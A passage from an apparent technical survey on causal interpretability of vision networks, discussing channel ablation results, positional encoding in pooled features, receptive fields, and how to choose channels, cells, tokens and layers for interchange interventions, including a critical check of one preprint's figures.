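Suppose the base shows two cars, one on the left and one on the right, and the concept-level model has separate variables for their wheels, $W_{\text{left}}$ and $W_{\text{right}}$. Taking the wheel channel from a source without wheels removes both. A source with a wheel only on the right puts the channel in the desired state, with the left wheel absent and the right wheel present, but the swap still overwrites both variables. A channel replaced at every position therefore cannot serve as the site for $W_{\text{left}}$ alone. The experimenter would have to restrict the swap to some of the cells, or find channels that respond to wheels only on the left.

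### Removing channels from scene classifiers

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, tested how removing a channel, which they call a unit, affects a network. An earlier paper had found that channels with a strong preference for one class matter little for overall accuracy, and had questioned whether such channels deserve study. Zhou and colleagues instead examined the effect on each class separately. They used AlexNet and ResNet-18, trained on either ImageNet or Places, a collection of photographs of 365 scene types. They removed a channel by setting its weights and bias to zero.

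One channel in the last convolutional layer of the Places-trained AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 percentage points and on "bedroom" by 15. Removing a channel that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the layer's channels, removal lowered accuracy on at least one scene type by over 10 points. These are the largest losses among 365 classes with 200 test images each, so chance probably accounts for some of the smaller ones.

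They also removed channels one at a time, each time choosing the channel whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Averaged over the scene types, the first five removals lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 points and the first ten by more than 40, while removing randomly chosen channels had almost no effect. In the ImageNet-trained AlexNet, they found a channel that responds to wheels, and wheels are an important part of the three classes most affected by its removal.

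In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) extended this to a VGG-16 trained on the 365 scene types. Its last convolutional layer has 512 channels. For each scene type, they ranked the channels by how much accuracy on training images fell when each was removed alone. They then removed groups of channels and measured accuracy on held-out images, which guards against selecting channels that mattered only by chance. Each test was to distinguish one scene type from all the others, on a balanced set where guessing gives 50% accuracy. The results for "ski resort" were as follows.

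| Channels removed | Accuracy, "ski resort" against the rest | Accuracy, all 365 scene types |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other scene types behaved similarly. On average, removing the 20 most important channels left 53.0% accuracy on the affected type, while removing the other 492 instead reduced accuracy by only 3.6 points.

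To find out what the channels respond to, Bau and colleagues marked the image regions where each channel's response was in its top 1% and compared them with regions that a separate network had labelled. The four channels that mattered most for "ski resort" matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. The layer's channels together matched 51 object classes, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

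So a scene type can depend on about 4% of a layer's channels, many of which detect objects, even though the evidence for a scene such as a ski resort may cover the whole photograph. This is a problem for the simple version of the hypothesis that global concepts become diffuse. It also complicates the alignment, because if the concept-level model contains both "ski resort" and "tree", the two variables will probably compete for the same channels.

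Newer work finds a similar concentration for object classes. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, estimated how much each channel of a ResNet-50 adds to the score of the network's chosen label. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds its input from a few learned patterns, to find groups of channels that contribute together. Removing 2% of a layer's channels greatly reduced accuracy on the class "black widow", a spider, and left other classes largely unaffected. With only the selected channels left, the network could classify only that spider. The learned groups also corresponded to classes more closely than individual channels did, which is a reason to let $S$ contain several channels. Removal had weaker effects when the same approach was applied to a vision transformer.

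Training also affects how concentrated a concept is. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet with dropout, switching off a random half of the last convolutional layer's channels in each training batch. Removing any one channel from this version did much less damage to the class it affected most, and fewer channels matched a recognizable concept. Overall accuracy was only 2% lower. Two networks with the same design and training photographs could therefore give very different scores for single-channel swaps.

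### What removal leaves open

Removal shows that the network needs a channel, but not that the channel carries the value of the concept. Suppose a network labels a photograph "street" when

$$a + w + b > 3.5,$$

where $w$ and $b$ are 1 if a wheel and a building front are visible and 0 if not, and $a$ is a channel with the value 2 on every photograph. Removing $a$ leaves a sum of at most 2, so the network never outputs "street" again. By this measure, $a$ is as important as a channel can be. But a swap replaces 2 with 2 and changes nothing, so $a$ scores 0 on informative pairs for any concept.

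Removal can also miss channels that do carry the concept. Suppose two channels, $w_1$ and $w_2$, both detect wheels, and the network outputs "street" when

$$\max(w_1, w_2) + b > 1.5.$$

Removing either $w_1$ or $w_2$ alone has no effect, because the other channel still detects the wheel. Swapping $w_1$ alone works when the source has a wheel and the base has none. It fails when only the base has a wheel, because $w_2$ still detects it. Both cases are equally common in a crossed set, so swapping $w_1$ alone scores 50% on informative pairs, while swapping both channels scores 100%.

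Keeping only 20 channels, as Bau and colleagues did in one test, is more informative than removing 20. A channel with a constant value can't distinguish ski resorts from other places, so at least some of the 20 must vary with the scene. But an interchange intervention that copies their values from a ski resort image into a base image of a bedroom might not change the predicted label to "ski resort". Setting the other 492 channels to zero also removes the evidence for competing labels, whereas the interchange intervention leaves the base's channels for beds and sofas in place, and these continue to support "bedroom".

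An analysis of misleading images in the same paper suggests that both groups of channels matter. Bau and colleagues altered a photograph of a ski resort almost invisibly so that the network labelled it "bedroom". The responses for snow, mountains, houses and trees fell, and those for beds, heads and sofas rose. Over 1,000 altered images, the channels that changed most were the ones important to the original label or the new one. It therefore makes sense to include the important channels of both scene types in $S$ when swapping between them, perhaps 40 channels instead of 20. An experimenter who uses only the source's channels may get a poor score and wrongly conclude that the scene type is represented diffusely.

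### Concepts that need several channels

Even if a concept has a channel that matches it well, other channels may hold part of the information. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, compared the best single filter for a concept with a learned combination. They used more than 60,000 images annotated with 1,197 concepts, including scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each concept, they trained a small classifier on the channel averages $z_c$ of an AlexNet layer,

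$$p(\text{concept present}) = \sigma\Big(\beta + \sum_c v_c z_c\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ converts the sum to a probability and $v_c$ and $\beta$ are learned. They also trained classifiers on the most heavily weighted channels alone. In a second task, they used the channels to mark which parts of the image contain the concept.

The combination did at least as well as the best single filter for 76% to 92% of the concepts, depending on the layer and the task. Many of the exceptions were concepts with few training examples. Even for colours, combinations did up to four times better than single filters.

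When the task was to detect whether a concept is present, accuracy for scenes came close to its best with about 15 of the last layer's filters, while most other categories needed up to 50. We might expect the opposite if global concepts were diffuse across channels. The order is less clear in the second task, where parts and materials did best with 8 filters, objects with 16 and colours with 128. The second task can't include scenes because the dataset has no outlines for them. Fong and Vedaldi attribute the decline beyond 8 filters for parts and materials to less stable training, so 8 may not be the number these concepts need.

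These results come from reading information out of the network, but the label the network predicts may depend on far fewer filters. The numbers still help in choosing the size of $S$ or the number of directions $k$. For example, *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) limits one of its comparison methods to 16 filters per concept, following Fong and Vedaldi's recommendation for objects.

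A channel can also respond to more than one concept. Fong and Vedaldi show a filter that responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, so swapping it could affect all three. A channel may matter to several classes because they share a concept, as breeds of dog do, or because it responds to unrelated concepts. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes these cases by examining which channels of the preceding layer the response depends on for each class. If a wheel channel also responds to clocks, swapping it can bring in a clock from the source, but this can be detected only if some of the pairs differ in clocks. A learned direction can in principle separate the two concepts if other channels respond to only one of them.

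### Position in the channels

Averaging removes the positions within a channel, but a network can still encode position by using different channels for different parts of the image. If one channel responds only to things on the left, its average indicates whether something is there. A filter applies the same weights everywhere, but its response can still depend on position because convolutional networks usually surround the image with a border of zeros, which the filter can detect near the edge. Later layers can then pass this information inwards.

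Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, tested how much information about position survives when each channel is averaged over the image. They placed a small photograph in one square of an otherwise black grid and trained a ResNet-18 to report the square from the channel averages alone. Its accuracy was 100%, even on a 7 × 7 grid. When they shuffled the order of the averages before the final layer, accuracy on this grid fell to 21.4%. The same shuffling reduced object recognition accuracy only from 82.1% to 69.9%. They conclude that reporting position depends much more on channel order than recognizing the object does. This ResNet-18 was trained to report position, but the researchers could also read position from frozen networks trained to classify or segment images.

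They then looked for channels that encode position in a network that assigns a class to every pixel of a street photograph. They mirrored each photograph and recorded which of the 2,048 channel averages changed most. Removing the top 500 channels lowered the network's overlap score, which compares predicted and true regions, from 74.0% to 64.7%. Removing 500 random channels lowered it to 70.5%. Mirroring also changes which way objects face, so they repeated the ranking with mirrored filters and got a similar pattern.

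Using photographs with pedestrians on only one side, they also identified channels for the left and the right. Removing the top 10 left channels lowered the score on the left half of the image by 0.6 points, compared with 0.08 for the top 10 right channels. So intervening on channels alone may sometimes be enough to target the wheel on the left, but an effect of 0.6 points doesn't guarantee a clean swap. Labelling every pixel also requires information about position that labelling a whole scene does not.

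The more immediate problem for an experimenter is that swapping a channel may copy the wheel's position from the source image along with the wheel. This can happen even at the last feature map of a ResNet-50, and the experimenter can detect it only by using image pairs in which the wheel's position differs.

### DAS on a ResNet-18

Unlike the removal studies, a 2024 student project at Stanford performed actual interchange interventions with learned directions. Bunnapradist, in *Interchange Interventions on Vision Models*, applied DAS to a ResNet-18 that had learned three invented classes of simple drawings. Each image contained two coloured shapes on a plain background:

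| Class | Shapes | Background |
|---|---|---|
| blicket | purple circle, green square | yellow |
| dax | purple circle, red triangle | pink |
| wug | green square, red triangle | blue |

The network trained on 960 images and classified the test images perfectly. Bunnapradist made 60 pairs for each of three concepts. In each pair, the source was a copy of the base with one feature changed to that of another class. For example, the source might be a blicket on a pink background, and the prediction after the swap would be "dax". The IIA was 95% for background colour, 76% for shape colour and 68% for shape type.

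Bunnapradist concludes that the network relies most on background colour, but the dataset makes it hard to learn much from this. As Bunnapradist points out, the background alone determines the class, so a network could ignore the shapes and still get every image right. The two shapes also determine the class, as do their colours. Because all three concepts coincide perfectly in training, the ranking may reflect only which one was easiest to learn from this dataset.

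The scores are also hard to interpret. They come only from minimal pairs, on which replacing an entire layer can also score well. An IIA of 95% may therefore show only that the network calls a blicket on a pink background a dax, which Bunnapradist could have checked without intervening. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a study of language models, measures how far switching the whole input moves the output, and how far replacing the whole state at a site moves it. The student project reports neither measurement.

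All pairs in the project are informative, so a swap with no effect would score 0. If the network relied on the background alone, swapping shape type should score close to that, but it scored 68%. Perhaps the network also uses shapes, or DAS may have found directions that happen to produce the desired labels. The paper doesn't state the layer, the number of swapped directions or whether the scored pairs were separate from those used for learning. In the usual procedure, described in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), the experimenter measures IIA on new pairs. If DAS worked on the 512 channel averages, even a single direction would have 511 adjustable values to fit to 60 pairs.

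Some expected labels may also be wrong. In the paper's example, the expected label after turning a blicket's square into a triangle is "wug", although a circle and a triangle make a dax. A caption gives the right label for a similar case, so the mistake may be only in the text. With 60 pairs per concept, the gap between 76% and 68% is about as large as its standard error.

Background colour has the highest IIA of the three concepts, possibly because it covers the most area. The two shapes together cover less than 3% of an image and the background covers the rest, so a network that averages its channels over the image receives far more signal from a changed background than from a changed shape. Taken at face value, the scores go against the hypothesis, because background colour is also the most global of the three concepts.

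## Intervening on positions of the feature map, and at which layer

To change the wheel on the left of a photograph but not the one on the right, the experimenter has to swap only some of the cells in the feature map. This requires knowing which cells correspond to which part of the photograph, and that correspondence becomes less clear in deeper layers.

### From an image region to cells

Neighbouring cells of a feature map correspond to points a fixed number of pixels apart in the image, a distance called the stride. In ResNet-50's 14 × 14 map, the stride is 16. A wheel 48 pixels wide covers three cells across if its edges line up with the grid and touches four if they don't, so its support mask has between 9 and 16 of the map's 196 cells.

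The exact number depends on how much of a cell the wheel must cover for the cell to be included. Wang and Lu include a cell if the cue covers at least a quarter of it. Suppose the square around the wheel starts 4 pixels into a cell in both directions. Along each axis, it then covers 3/4, 1, 1 and 1/4 of four successive cells, and a cell's coverage is the product of its two fractions. Three of the four corner cells fall below a quarter (two at 3/16 and one at 1/16), which leaves 13 cells. In a cell that is only a quarter covered, the swap also replaces the asphalt or car door in the other three quarters.

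Resizing the mask to the size of the map also ignores a small offset. In the usual PyTorch version of ResNet-50, the filters that lower the resolution start centred on the first pixel. In a map with a stride of 16, cell $i$, counting from zero, therefore responds to an area centred on pixel $16i$, while the middle of its nominal square is about 8 pixels further on. At the last map, with a stride of 32, the offset is about 16 pixels, a third of the wheel's width.

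### Receptive fields

A cell's *receptive field* is the part of the image that can affect its values. Its width $R$ grows with each filter. If filter $l$ has width $k_l$ and moves $s_l$ positions at a time, then

$$R_l = R_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\,J_{l-1}, \qquad J_l = J_{l-1}\,s_l,$$

where $J$ is the stride and both quantities start at 1. ResNet-50's first filter is 7 wide and moves two pixels at a time, so $R = 7$ and $J = 2$. The pooling step after it is 3 wide and again moves two positions, which gives $R = 7 + 2 \times 2 = 11$ and $J = 4$. Every later 3 × 3 filter adds twice the current stride, so the receptive field grows faster in the deeper stages.

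The table gives the results at the end of each stage. The last column gives the number of cells, counted across the feature map, whose receptive fields overlap a 48-pixel wheel in the middle of the image.

| Map | Stride | Receptive field | Cells across that the wheel touches | Cells across that can depend on the wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 × 56 | 4 | 35 pixels | 12 or 13 | 20 or 21 |
| 28 × 28 | 8 | 91 pixels | 6 or 7 | 17 or 18 |
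| 14 × 14 | 16 | 267 pixels | 3 or 4 | 14 |
| 7 × 7 | 32 | 427 pixels | 2 or 3 | 7 |

By the end of the 14 × 14 stage, the receptive field is wider than the 224-pixel image, so every cell in the map can contain information about the wheel. Replacing only the 9 to 16 cells over the wheel may therefore leave some of that information in the other cells.

A cell usually depends more on the centre of its receptive field than on the edges, because more paths connect the centre to the cell. After two filters of width 3, for example, a cell depends on five positions of the input, with three paths from the middle position, two from each of its neighbours and one from each end. Cells over the wheel can therefore remain the most important ones many layers after the wheel has entered every other cell's receptive field.

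A small network with a row of 14 cells shows how the loss of control depends on the size of the mask. Each filter replaces a cell's value with half of its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's, and the output is the sum of all the cells. The part occupies three cells in the middle. Removing it from the input lowers each of those cells by 1, so the output falls by 3. After one filter, five cells differ, by 0.25, 0.75, 1, 0.75 and 0.25. Swapping the original three cells at this point changes the output by 2.5, or 83% of the full effect. The background occupies the other 11 cells and can be changed instead of the part. If we ignore the ends of the row, the shares of the full effect are as follows.

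| Filters applied before the swap | Part, 3 cells | Part, mask widened to 5 cells | Background, 11 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The filters mix the part and the background in the same way, but far more of the background's effect stays inside its mask. A comparison between a small part and a large region must therefore account for mask size.

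### The concept's place in both images

Suppose the base shows a car on the left, the source shows one on the right, and both photographs have a building front. In the concept-level model, a wheel is visible in both, so swapping $W$ should leave the label at "street". If the experimenter swaps only the cells over the base's wheel, these cells receive the source's empty asphalt, so the wheel disappears and the label may change. Swapping only the cells over the source's wheel produces a street with two wheels. The label would stay "street", but a network that counts wheels would give the wrong number.

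The mask should therefore be the union of the two support masks,

$$M = M_b \cup M_s .$$

When only one image has a wheel, the union is that wheel's mask. With two wheels in different places, the union doubles to between 18 and 32 cells at stride 16, and the swap also transfers whatever surrounds the wheels. Matched pairs with the wheel in the same place avoid this.

An alternative is to move the source's wheel cells to the position of the base's wheel. Convolutional filters apply the same weights everywhere, so a state computed on the right of the image can often be used on the left. The state may still contain some information about its old position, as the experiments on reading position from channel averages suggest.

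### Chosen channels at chosen cells

The experimenter can combine a mask $M$ with a set of channels $S$:

$$F'_{ijc} = \begin{cases} F^{s}_{ijc} & \text{if } (i,j) \in M \text{ and } c \in S,\\ F^{b}_{ijc} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With 9 cells and 20 channels, this replaces 180 of the 200,704 numbers in ResNet-50's 14 × 14 map. It also gives $W_{\text{left}}$ and $W_{\text{right}}$ separate sites and, as in the four-cell network, keeps the swap from transferring grass along with the wheel. To use DAS, the experimenter applies the same learned rotation in each masked cell and leaves the other cells unchanged.

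An early example is *GAN Dissection* (2018), in which Bau, Zhu and colleagues studied image generators, networks that turn random numbers into pictures through a series of feature maps. They found channels associated with doors, then set 20 of them to a high value at a chosen position of the map. If the position was on a building, a door appeared in a size and style that suited the wall, but no door appeared if the position was in the sky.

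The inserted values are constants, not activations from a second image, so this is not an interchange intervention. But the result is relevant to interchange interventions, because copying a wheel's activations into cells that cover sky may likewise have no effect, even if those channels encode wheels. A low score on such pairs would therefore be weak evidence about the site.

### Training a network to keep four digits apart

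In the four-digit pointer task, the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer, so the positions of the concepts are known in advance. Geiger and colleagues divided the feature map after the first pooling step of a ResNet-18 into quadrants. They aligned each quadrant, with all its channels, with the identity of the digit at the same position in the image. In early trials, the alignment worked only if each quadrant lay directly over its digit, and aligning layers closer to the output did not work.

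Receptive fields may explain this. After the first pooling step, each cell depends on an area 11 pixels wide. If each digit keeps its usual 28 × 28 pixels, a quadrant has 7 × 7 cells, and only the cells along the inner borders depend on pixels from a neighbouring digit. They reach at most five pixels into its margin, which is mostly blank. In the last map of a ResNet-18, the receptive field is 435 pixels wide, so every cell can depend on all four digits.

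*Interchange intervention training* turns the test into a training objective. Geiger and colleagues swapped a quadrant between two images, used the causal model to compute the resulting answer, and adjusted the network's weights so that its output moved towards that answer. Layers before the swap received weight updates from both the base's run and the source's run. The researchers also swapped states between different quadrants, for instance putting the source's top-left state into the base's bottom-right quadrant. They call these typed interventions because all four variables have the same type, a digit from 0 to 9.

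In the training images, the digits 1 to 3 never appeared at the top right, 4 to 6 never at the bottom left, and 0 and 7 to 9 never at the bottom right. The test images contained these combinations of digit and position.

| Training | Correct answers, training / test | IIA, training / test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.10% / 0.00% | 88.80% / 20.60% |
| Reading each digit from its quadrant | 99.64% / 0.00% | 89.35% / 20.50% |
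| Swapping quadrants of the images | 99.40% / 90.90% | 98.90% / 92.00% |
| Interchange intervention training | 99.60% / 93.93% | 99.00% / 94.85% |
| The same plus reading digits | 99.60% / 96.01% | 99.10% / 96.64% |
| Without swaps between different quadrants | 99.41% / 0.09% | 99.47% / 16.88% |

Training small classifiers to read each digit from its quadrant hardly changed the IIA by itself. The information became easier to read but no more useful to the network. The last row shows that the gain on new combinations came from typed swaps, which can put a 2 at the top right even if no training image has one there, whereas swaps between matching quadrants cannot.

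The standard network's 88.80% is weaker evidence than it looks that an ordinary ResNet keeps the digits in separate places. Geiger and colleagues take it as a sign of modularity produced by convolution, but many swaps should leave the answer unchanged. If all digits are equally common, swapping the top-right digit changes the predicted answer with probability $0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.36$, either of the bottom digits with probability 0.27, and the pointer with probability $0.66 \times 0.9 = 0.59$. Averaged over the four sites, the swap leaves the answer unchanged in about 63% of pairs, so a network that ignored the swap but answered ordinary images correctly would score about 63%.

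Second, swapping a quadrant this early in the network is almost the same as cutting a digit out of one picture and pasting it into another. The quadrant contains strokes and edges, and later layers still have to compute the digit from them. The network trained on images with swapped quadrants reached a test IIA of 92.00% without any training on internal swaps, as we would expect if the two operations are nearly equivalent at this layer. A high IIA there supports the claim that the answer depends on the digits in the right way, but it doesn't show that the network has already computed their identities at the site.

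The table also describes what a network can be trained to do. It does not show whether an ordinary network, trained only on photographs and labels, keeps a wheel's influence in the wheel's cells.

### How long a region keeps control

Wang and Lu address this for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. Their base is an image $x$ with a visual cue $q$, such as a water background behind a bird, and their source $x^{\setminus q}$ is a matched image without the cue. They map the cue to a mask $M_l$ of cells or patch tokens at layer $l$, replace only the masked states and run the rest of the network:

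$$\tilde h_l = (1 - M_l) \odot h_l(x) + M_l \odot h_l(x^{\setminus q}).$$

They repeat this at 17 sites in ResNet-50 (the output of the first layers and of each of the 16 blocks) and at 13 in ViT-B/16 (the initial patch tokens and the output of each of the 12 blocks). Each swap starts from the unaltered runs, so the effects don't accumulate. The ViT masks never include the class token.

Two numbers describe each site. *Locality* is the share of the total difference between the two runs that lies inside the mask, where $u$ runs over cells or tokens:

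$$\text{Loc}_l = \frac{\sum_{u \in M_l} \lVert h_l(x)_u - h_l(x^{\setminus q})_u \rVert}{\sum_{u} \lVert h_l(x)_u - h_l(x^{\setminus q})_u \rVert}.$$

*Withdrawability*, or local control, is the share of the cue's effect on the output that the swap removes. With $z_c$ the score of the label that the network gave the original image,

$$\text{Ctrl}_l = \frac{z_c(x) - z_c(\tilde h_l)}{z_c(x) - z_c(x^{\setminus q})}.$$

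If the score is 6.0 with the cue and 4.0 without it, and the swap lowers the score from 6.0 to 4.4, then $\text{Ctrl}_l = 1.6/2.0 = 0.8$. Wang and Lu treat the cue as locked in by the network once $\text{Ctrl}_l$ stays at or below 0.20 for three sites in a row. They place the fall in locality at the first of two consecutive sites where locality is at most half its initial value.

The cues come from the composited datasets Waterbirds and UrbanCars. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, and the background matches the bird's class in 95% of them. UrbanCars has 8,000 training images, in which both the background and an additional object match the type of car with a probability of 95%. Wang and Lu first fine-tuned both networks on each dataset, so the networks were likely to have learned to rely on the cues.

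| Images and network | Locality fell before control | Control lost | Median depth of the loss (middle half of cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 84.7% | 90.8% | 0.61 (0.54–0.69) |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | 88.5% | 93.1% | 0.57 (0.50–0.65) |
| UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 86.2% | 0.66 (0.57–0.75) |
| UrbanCars, ViT-B/16 | 82.9% | 89.4% | 0.62 (0.54–0.71) |

Depth runs from 0 at the first site to 1 at the last. For ResNet-50, the medians fall around the tenth or eleventh block, in the 14 × 14 stage, where receptive fields are roughly 170 to 200 pixels wide. For ViT-B/16, they fall around the seventh block. Results were similar on two further collections of composited images, one with dogs and one with nine broad object categories, where median depths ranged from 0.60 to 0.67.

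Wang and Lu interpret this as a sequence in which the cue's influence first spreads beyond its original position while that position still controls the output, and some layers later the position loses that control. Swapping a region in a layer after that would give a low score to a concept that the network does use.

Separate curves for the background and the additional object in UrbanCars would be most useful for comparing local and global concepts, but the paper doesn't give them. It does report the two cues separately for a correction method in which a trained module fills in the masked states from the surrounding ones. The cue's remaining influence is measured on a scale where 1 means no correction and 0 means that the output matches the one for the image without the cue. It was 0.16 for the background and 0.20 for the object in ResNet-50, and 0.14 and 0.18 in ViT-B/16. Wang and Lu attribute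 the object's higher values to the fact that it covers fewer cells and interacts more strongly with nearby features.

They also report that control disappears before any usable layer in 6.3% of all pairs, more often when the cue is small and localized. More local cues therefore seem harder to remove from their own positions, contrary to what the hypothesis about local concepts might suggest. However, the row of 14 cells shows the same pattern simply because a small mask loses a larger share of its contents to its neighbours.

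### Checking the reported loss of control

Locality depends directly on the size of the mask. Suppose a bird fills 9 of the 49 cells of ResNet-50's last map, and the background mask covers the other 40. If the difference between the two runs spread evenly over the whole map, locality would still be 40/49, or 0.82. For locality to fall from near 1 to half its initial value, the nine bird cells together would have to change as much as the 40 background cells, or about 4.4 times as much per cell, even though the bird's pixels are the same in both images and the entire background is different.

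A corrected measure would subtract the share expected from an even spread. With $m$ the fraction of cells in the mask,

$$\text{Loc}'_l = \frac{\text{Loc}_l - m}{1 - m}$$

is 1 if the whole difference lies inside the mask and 0 if it is spread evenly. This would make backgrounds and small objects more comparable.

The percentages in the column "locality fell before control" also exclude some pairs. The main text describes them as shares of all validated pairs, but according to the paper's appendix, they cover only pairs in which locality fell and control was also lost. Many pairs could lack a clear fall in locality, particularly for backgrounds.

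For ResNet-50, we can check the loss of control at the last map by hand, because each cell there contributes separately to a label's score. The bias cancels when we compare two runs, so

$$\text{Ctrl}_{\text{last}} = \frac{\sum_{u \in M} w_c \cdot \big(h(x)_u - h(x^{\setminus q})_u\big)}{\sum_{u} w_c \cdot \big(h(x)_u - h(x^{\setminus q})_u\big)},$$

where $w_c$ contains the final layer's weights for label $c$. Local control at this site is therefore the masked cells' share of the change in the score. Wang and Lu describe control as staying low once lost, which would make it at most 0.20 here. In the example, the nine bird cells would then account for at least 80% of the effect of changing the background. Per cell, this is about 18 times as much as the background cells contribute.

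That is possible, since the network might respond to water mainly in cells that also contain a bird, or the contributions of different background cells might cancel out. But Karjauv's results make it surprising that this would happen in nine cases in ten. With the object blacked out, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 still assigned the object's class to at least one background cell in 28.7% of images, so background cells can provide evidence for a label on their own. We would expect them to do so more often after fine-tuning on images whose backgrounds nearly determine the label.

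Wang and Lu also widened the masks by one, two and four rings of cells to test whether growing receptive fields alone explain the loss of control. Wider masks kept control for longer, as in the row of 14 cells, but they report that a stable loss remained common even with the widest. This is hard to reconcile with the size of the maps. A bird with background all around it in a 7 × 7 map is at most five cells across, so widening the background mask by four rings covers the bird completely. In the 14 × 14 map, four rings cover any such bird up to eight cells, or 128 pixels, across. Once the mask includes the whole map, the swap reproduces the run on the source and $\text{Ctrl}_l$ is exactly 1. Wang and Lu mention a limit that leaves at least 10% of the cells outside the mask, but only for a different kind of widened mask.

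As another check, Wang and Lu replaced a random region of the same size that didn't overlap the cue, and this didn't reproduce the pattern. Such a region exists only if the cue covers at most half the cells. They leave out pairs without such a region, which must exclude most backgrounds, so the check mainly supports the results for the additional objects in UrbanCars.

In ViT-B/16, part of the loss of control follows from the design. Patch tokens can't affect the label after the twelfth block, so $\text{Ctrl}_l$ is 0 there for every cue. But the reported medians indicate that control usually disappears several blocks earlier, which doesn't follow from the design.

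The correction method gives weaker support than it appears to. When the researchers applied it at each layer in turn, it worked best before the loss of control in 83.4% to 91.0% of cases. But during training, they had applied the module to each image only at layers before that image's loss of control, so some of its later failures may come from a lack of training at those depths.

The paper's numbers also have smaller problems. The depth of a single pair in ResNet-50 can only be a multiple of 1/16, but the reported median of 0.61 is neither a multiple of 1/16 nor halfway between two adjacent ones. It might be an average over the three training runs, though the paper doesn't say so. The paper also gives two different worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds for what seems to be the same correction method, 85.4% in one place and 93.1% to 94.5% in another. It is a new preprint, and nobody appears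 to have replicated it yet.

Even if all the figures are right, $\text{Ctrl}_l$ is a narrower test than IIA with a full concept-level model. It measures the score of one label and doesn't check whether the swap affects other concepts. The source always lacks the cue, so the swaps only remove evidence. Because the pairs are minimal, the test can detect when a region is too small to contain the cue's influence, but not when it is too large.

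The analysis also included only the pairs that had a large enough effect on the score, which were 51.4% of those that passed the quality checks across the two datasets and networks. Even for these pairs, the choice of source mattered. Wang and Lu compared two ways of replacing the background on 2,312 images. The depths at which control disappeared were correlated (a rank correlation of 0.79), but they typically differed by 0.11 of the network's depth, or nearly two of ResNet-50's blocks.

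The general direction is plausible even without these figures, since receptive fields must spread a small part's influence. But the depth of 0.57 to 0.66 may not hold for another network, concept or mask.

### Choosing the layer

An experimenter can instead measure at which layer swapping an object's positions stops controlling the output in the network being studied. They reserve a set of minimal, informative pairs for choosing the layer, such as streets with and without a wheel in the same place. They exclude pairs whose source image the network gets wrong, because even a whole-layer swap would fail on these. At every block, they swap the wheel's cells with all their channels and record how often the output is as predicted. Any remaining failure means that the wheel's influence has partly left the mask or that the mask was inaccurate.

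Suppose the swap gives the predicted output on 97% of pairs at the end of the 56 × 56 stage, 95% at 28 × 28, 91% at 14 × 14 and 60% at 7 × 7. If the minimum was set at 90% beforehand, the deepest acceptable layer is the end of the 14 × 14 stage. A deeper layer is better because the network has had more opportunity to turn edges and colours into something like a wheel. A swap at the first stage would score higher, but it would be close to pasting pixels, as in the pointer task.

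Cell size also sets a limit. At stride 16, a 48-pixel wheel needs 9 to 16 cells, which cover 1.0 to 1.8 times the area of the square around it. At stride 32, it needs 4 to 9 cells, which cover 1.8 to 4 times that area, so the swap would include a good deal of the surrounding car and street. Keeping the stride to at most a third of the part's width limits this excess, and for the wheel this again favors the 14 × 14 map. A headlight 20 pixels wide would require the 56 × 56 map, which has a stride of 4.

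Cells can pass both checks without containing a separate wheel variable. To test for one, the experimenter can run DAS within the masked cells and see how many directions the swap needs. If 5 of the 1,024 directions work about as well as all of them, the network has probably computed a compact wheel variable by this layer. If the swap needs several hundred, the cells may hold only the information needed to compute one, and a slightly deeper layer may be better even if the mask gives less control there. The experimenter can also compare the swap with pasting the same region of the source image into the base image. If both produce the same output on nearly every pair, the experimenter has learned little from the swap that the image edit wouldn't have shown.

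The rule is to use the deepest layer where the mapped region still controls the output and the cells are small enough for the part, unless a nearby layer needs far fewer directions. The experimenter should fix this choice before calculating the IIA on new, crossed pairs, in which other concepts also differ, because trying 16 blocks and reporting the best one would inflate the score. Reporting the scores at neighbouring layers also helps, because a result that holds in only one block may be an accident of the chosen pairs.

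The first check is useless for a kitchen, because the support mask covers the entire map and every layer passes. Only the number of channels or directions can distinguish the layers. The rule will often pick different layers for wheels and kitchens, so a fair comparison would score both concepts at both layers.

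## Intervening on patch tokens

The patch tokens of a vision transformer form a grid, so an experimenter can swap a wheel's tokens much as they would swap the cells of a feature map. In ViT-B/16, a 48-pixel wheel again touches 9 to 16 tokens. But tokens can stop corresponding to an image region sooner than cells do. In ResNet-50, a cell's receptive field reaches the width of the image only after about a dozen blocks, whereas attention lets every patch token use information from every other token in the first block.

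### The choices in a token swap

The experimenter changes the tokens in a mask $M$ after some block. With the rotation $R$ and the $k$ swapped directions of DAS, the new state of token $t$ is

$$h'_t = h^{b}_t + R^{\top}P_kR\,\big(h^{s}_{\pi(t)} - h^{b}_t\big) \quad \text{for } t \in M,$$

and all other tokens keep their base state. The function $\pi$ specifies which source token supplies the replacement for each base token.

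If $M$ contains only one of the wheel's tokens, the others still hold the base's state, and the network can use them to determine whether the wheel is present. In models that process images together with text, *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* reports that replacing all the text tokens changed the answer in at most 2% of cases. In three larger models, replacing all the image tokens had the same effect as replacing the whole sequence. The image-token replacements covered the entire image, so they don't show how few tokens would have been enough.

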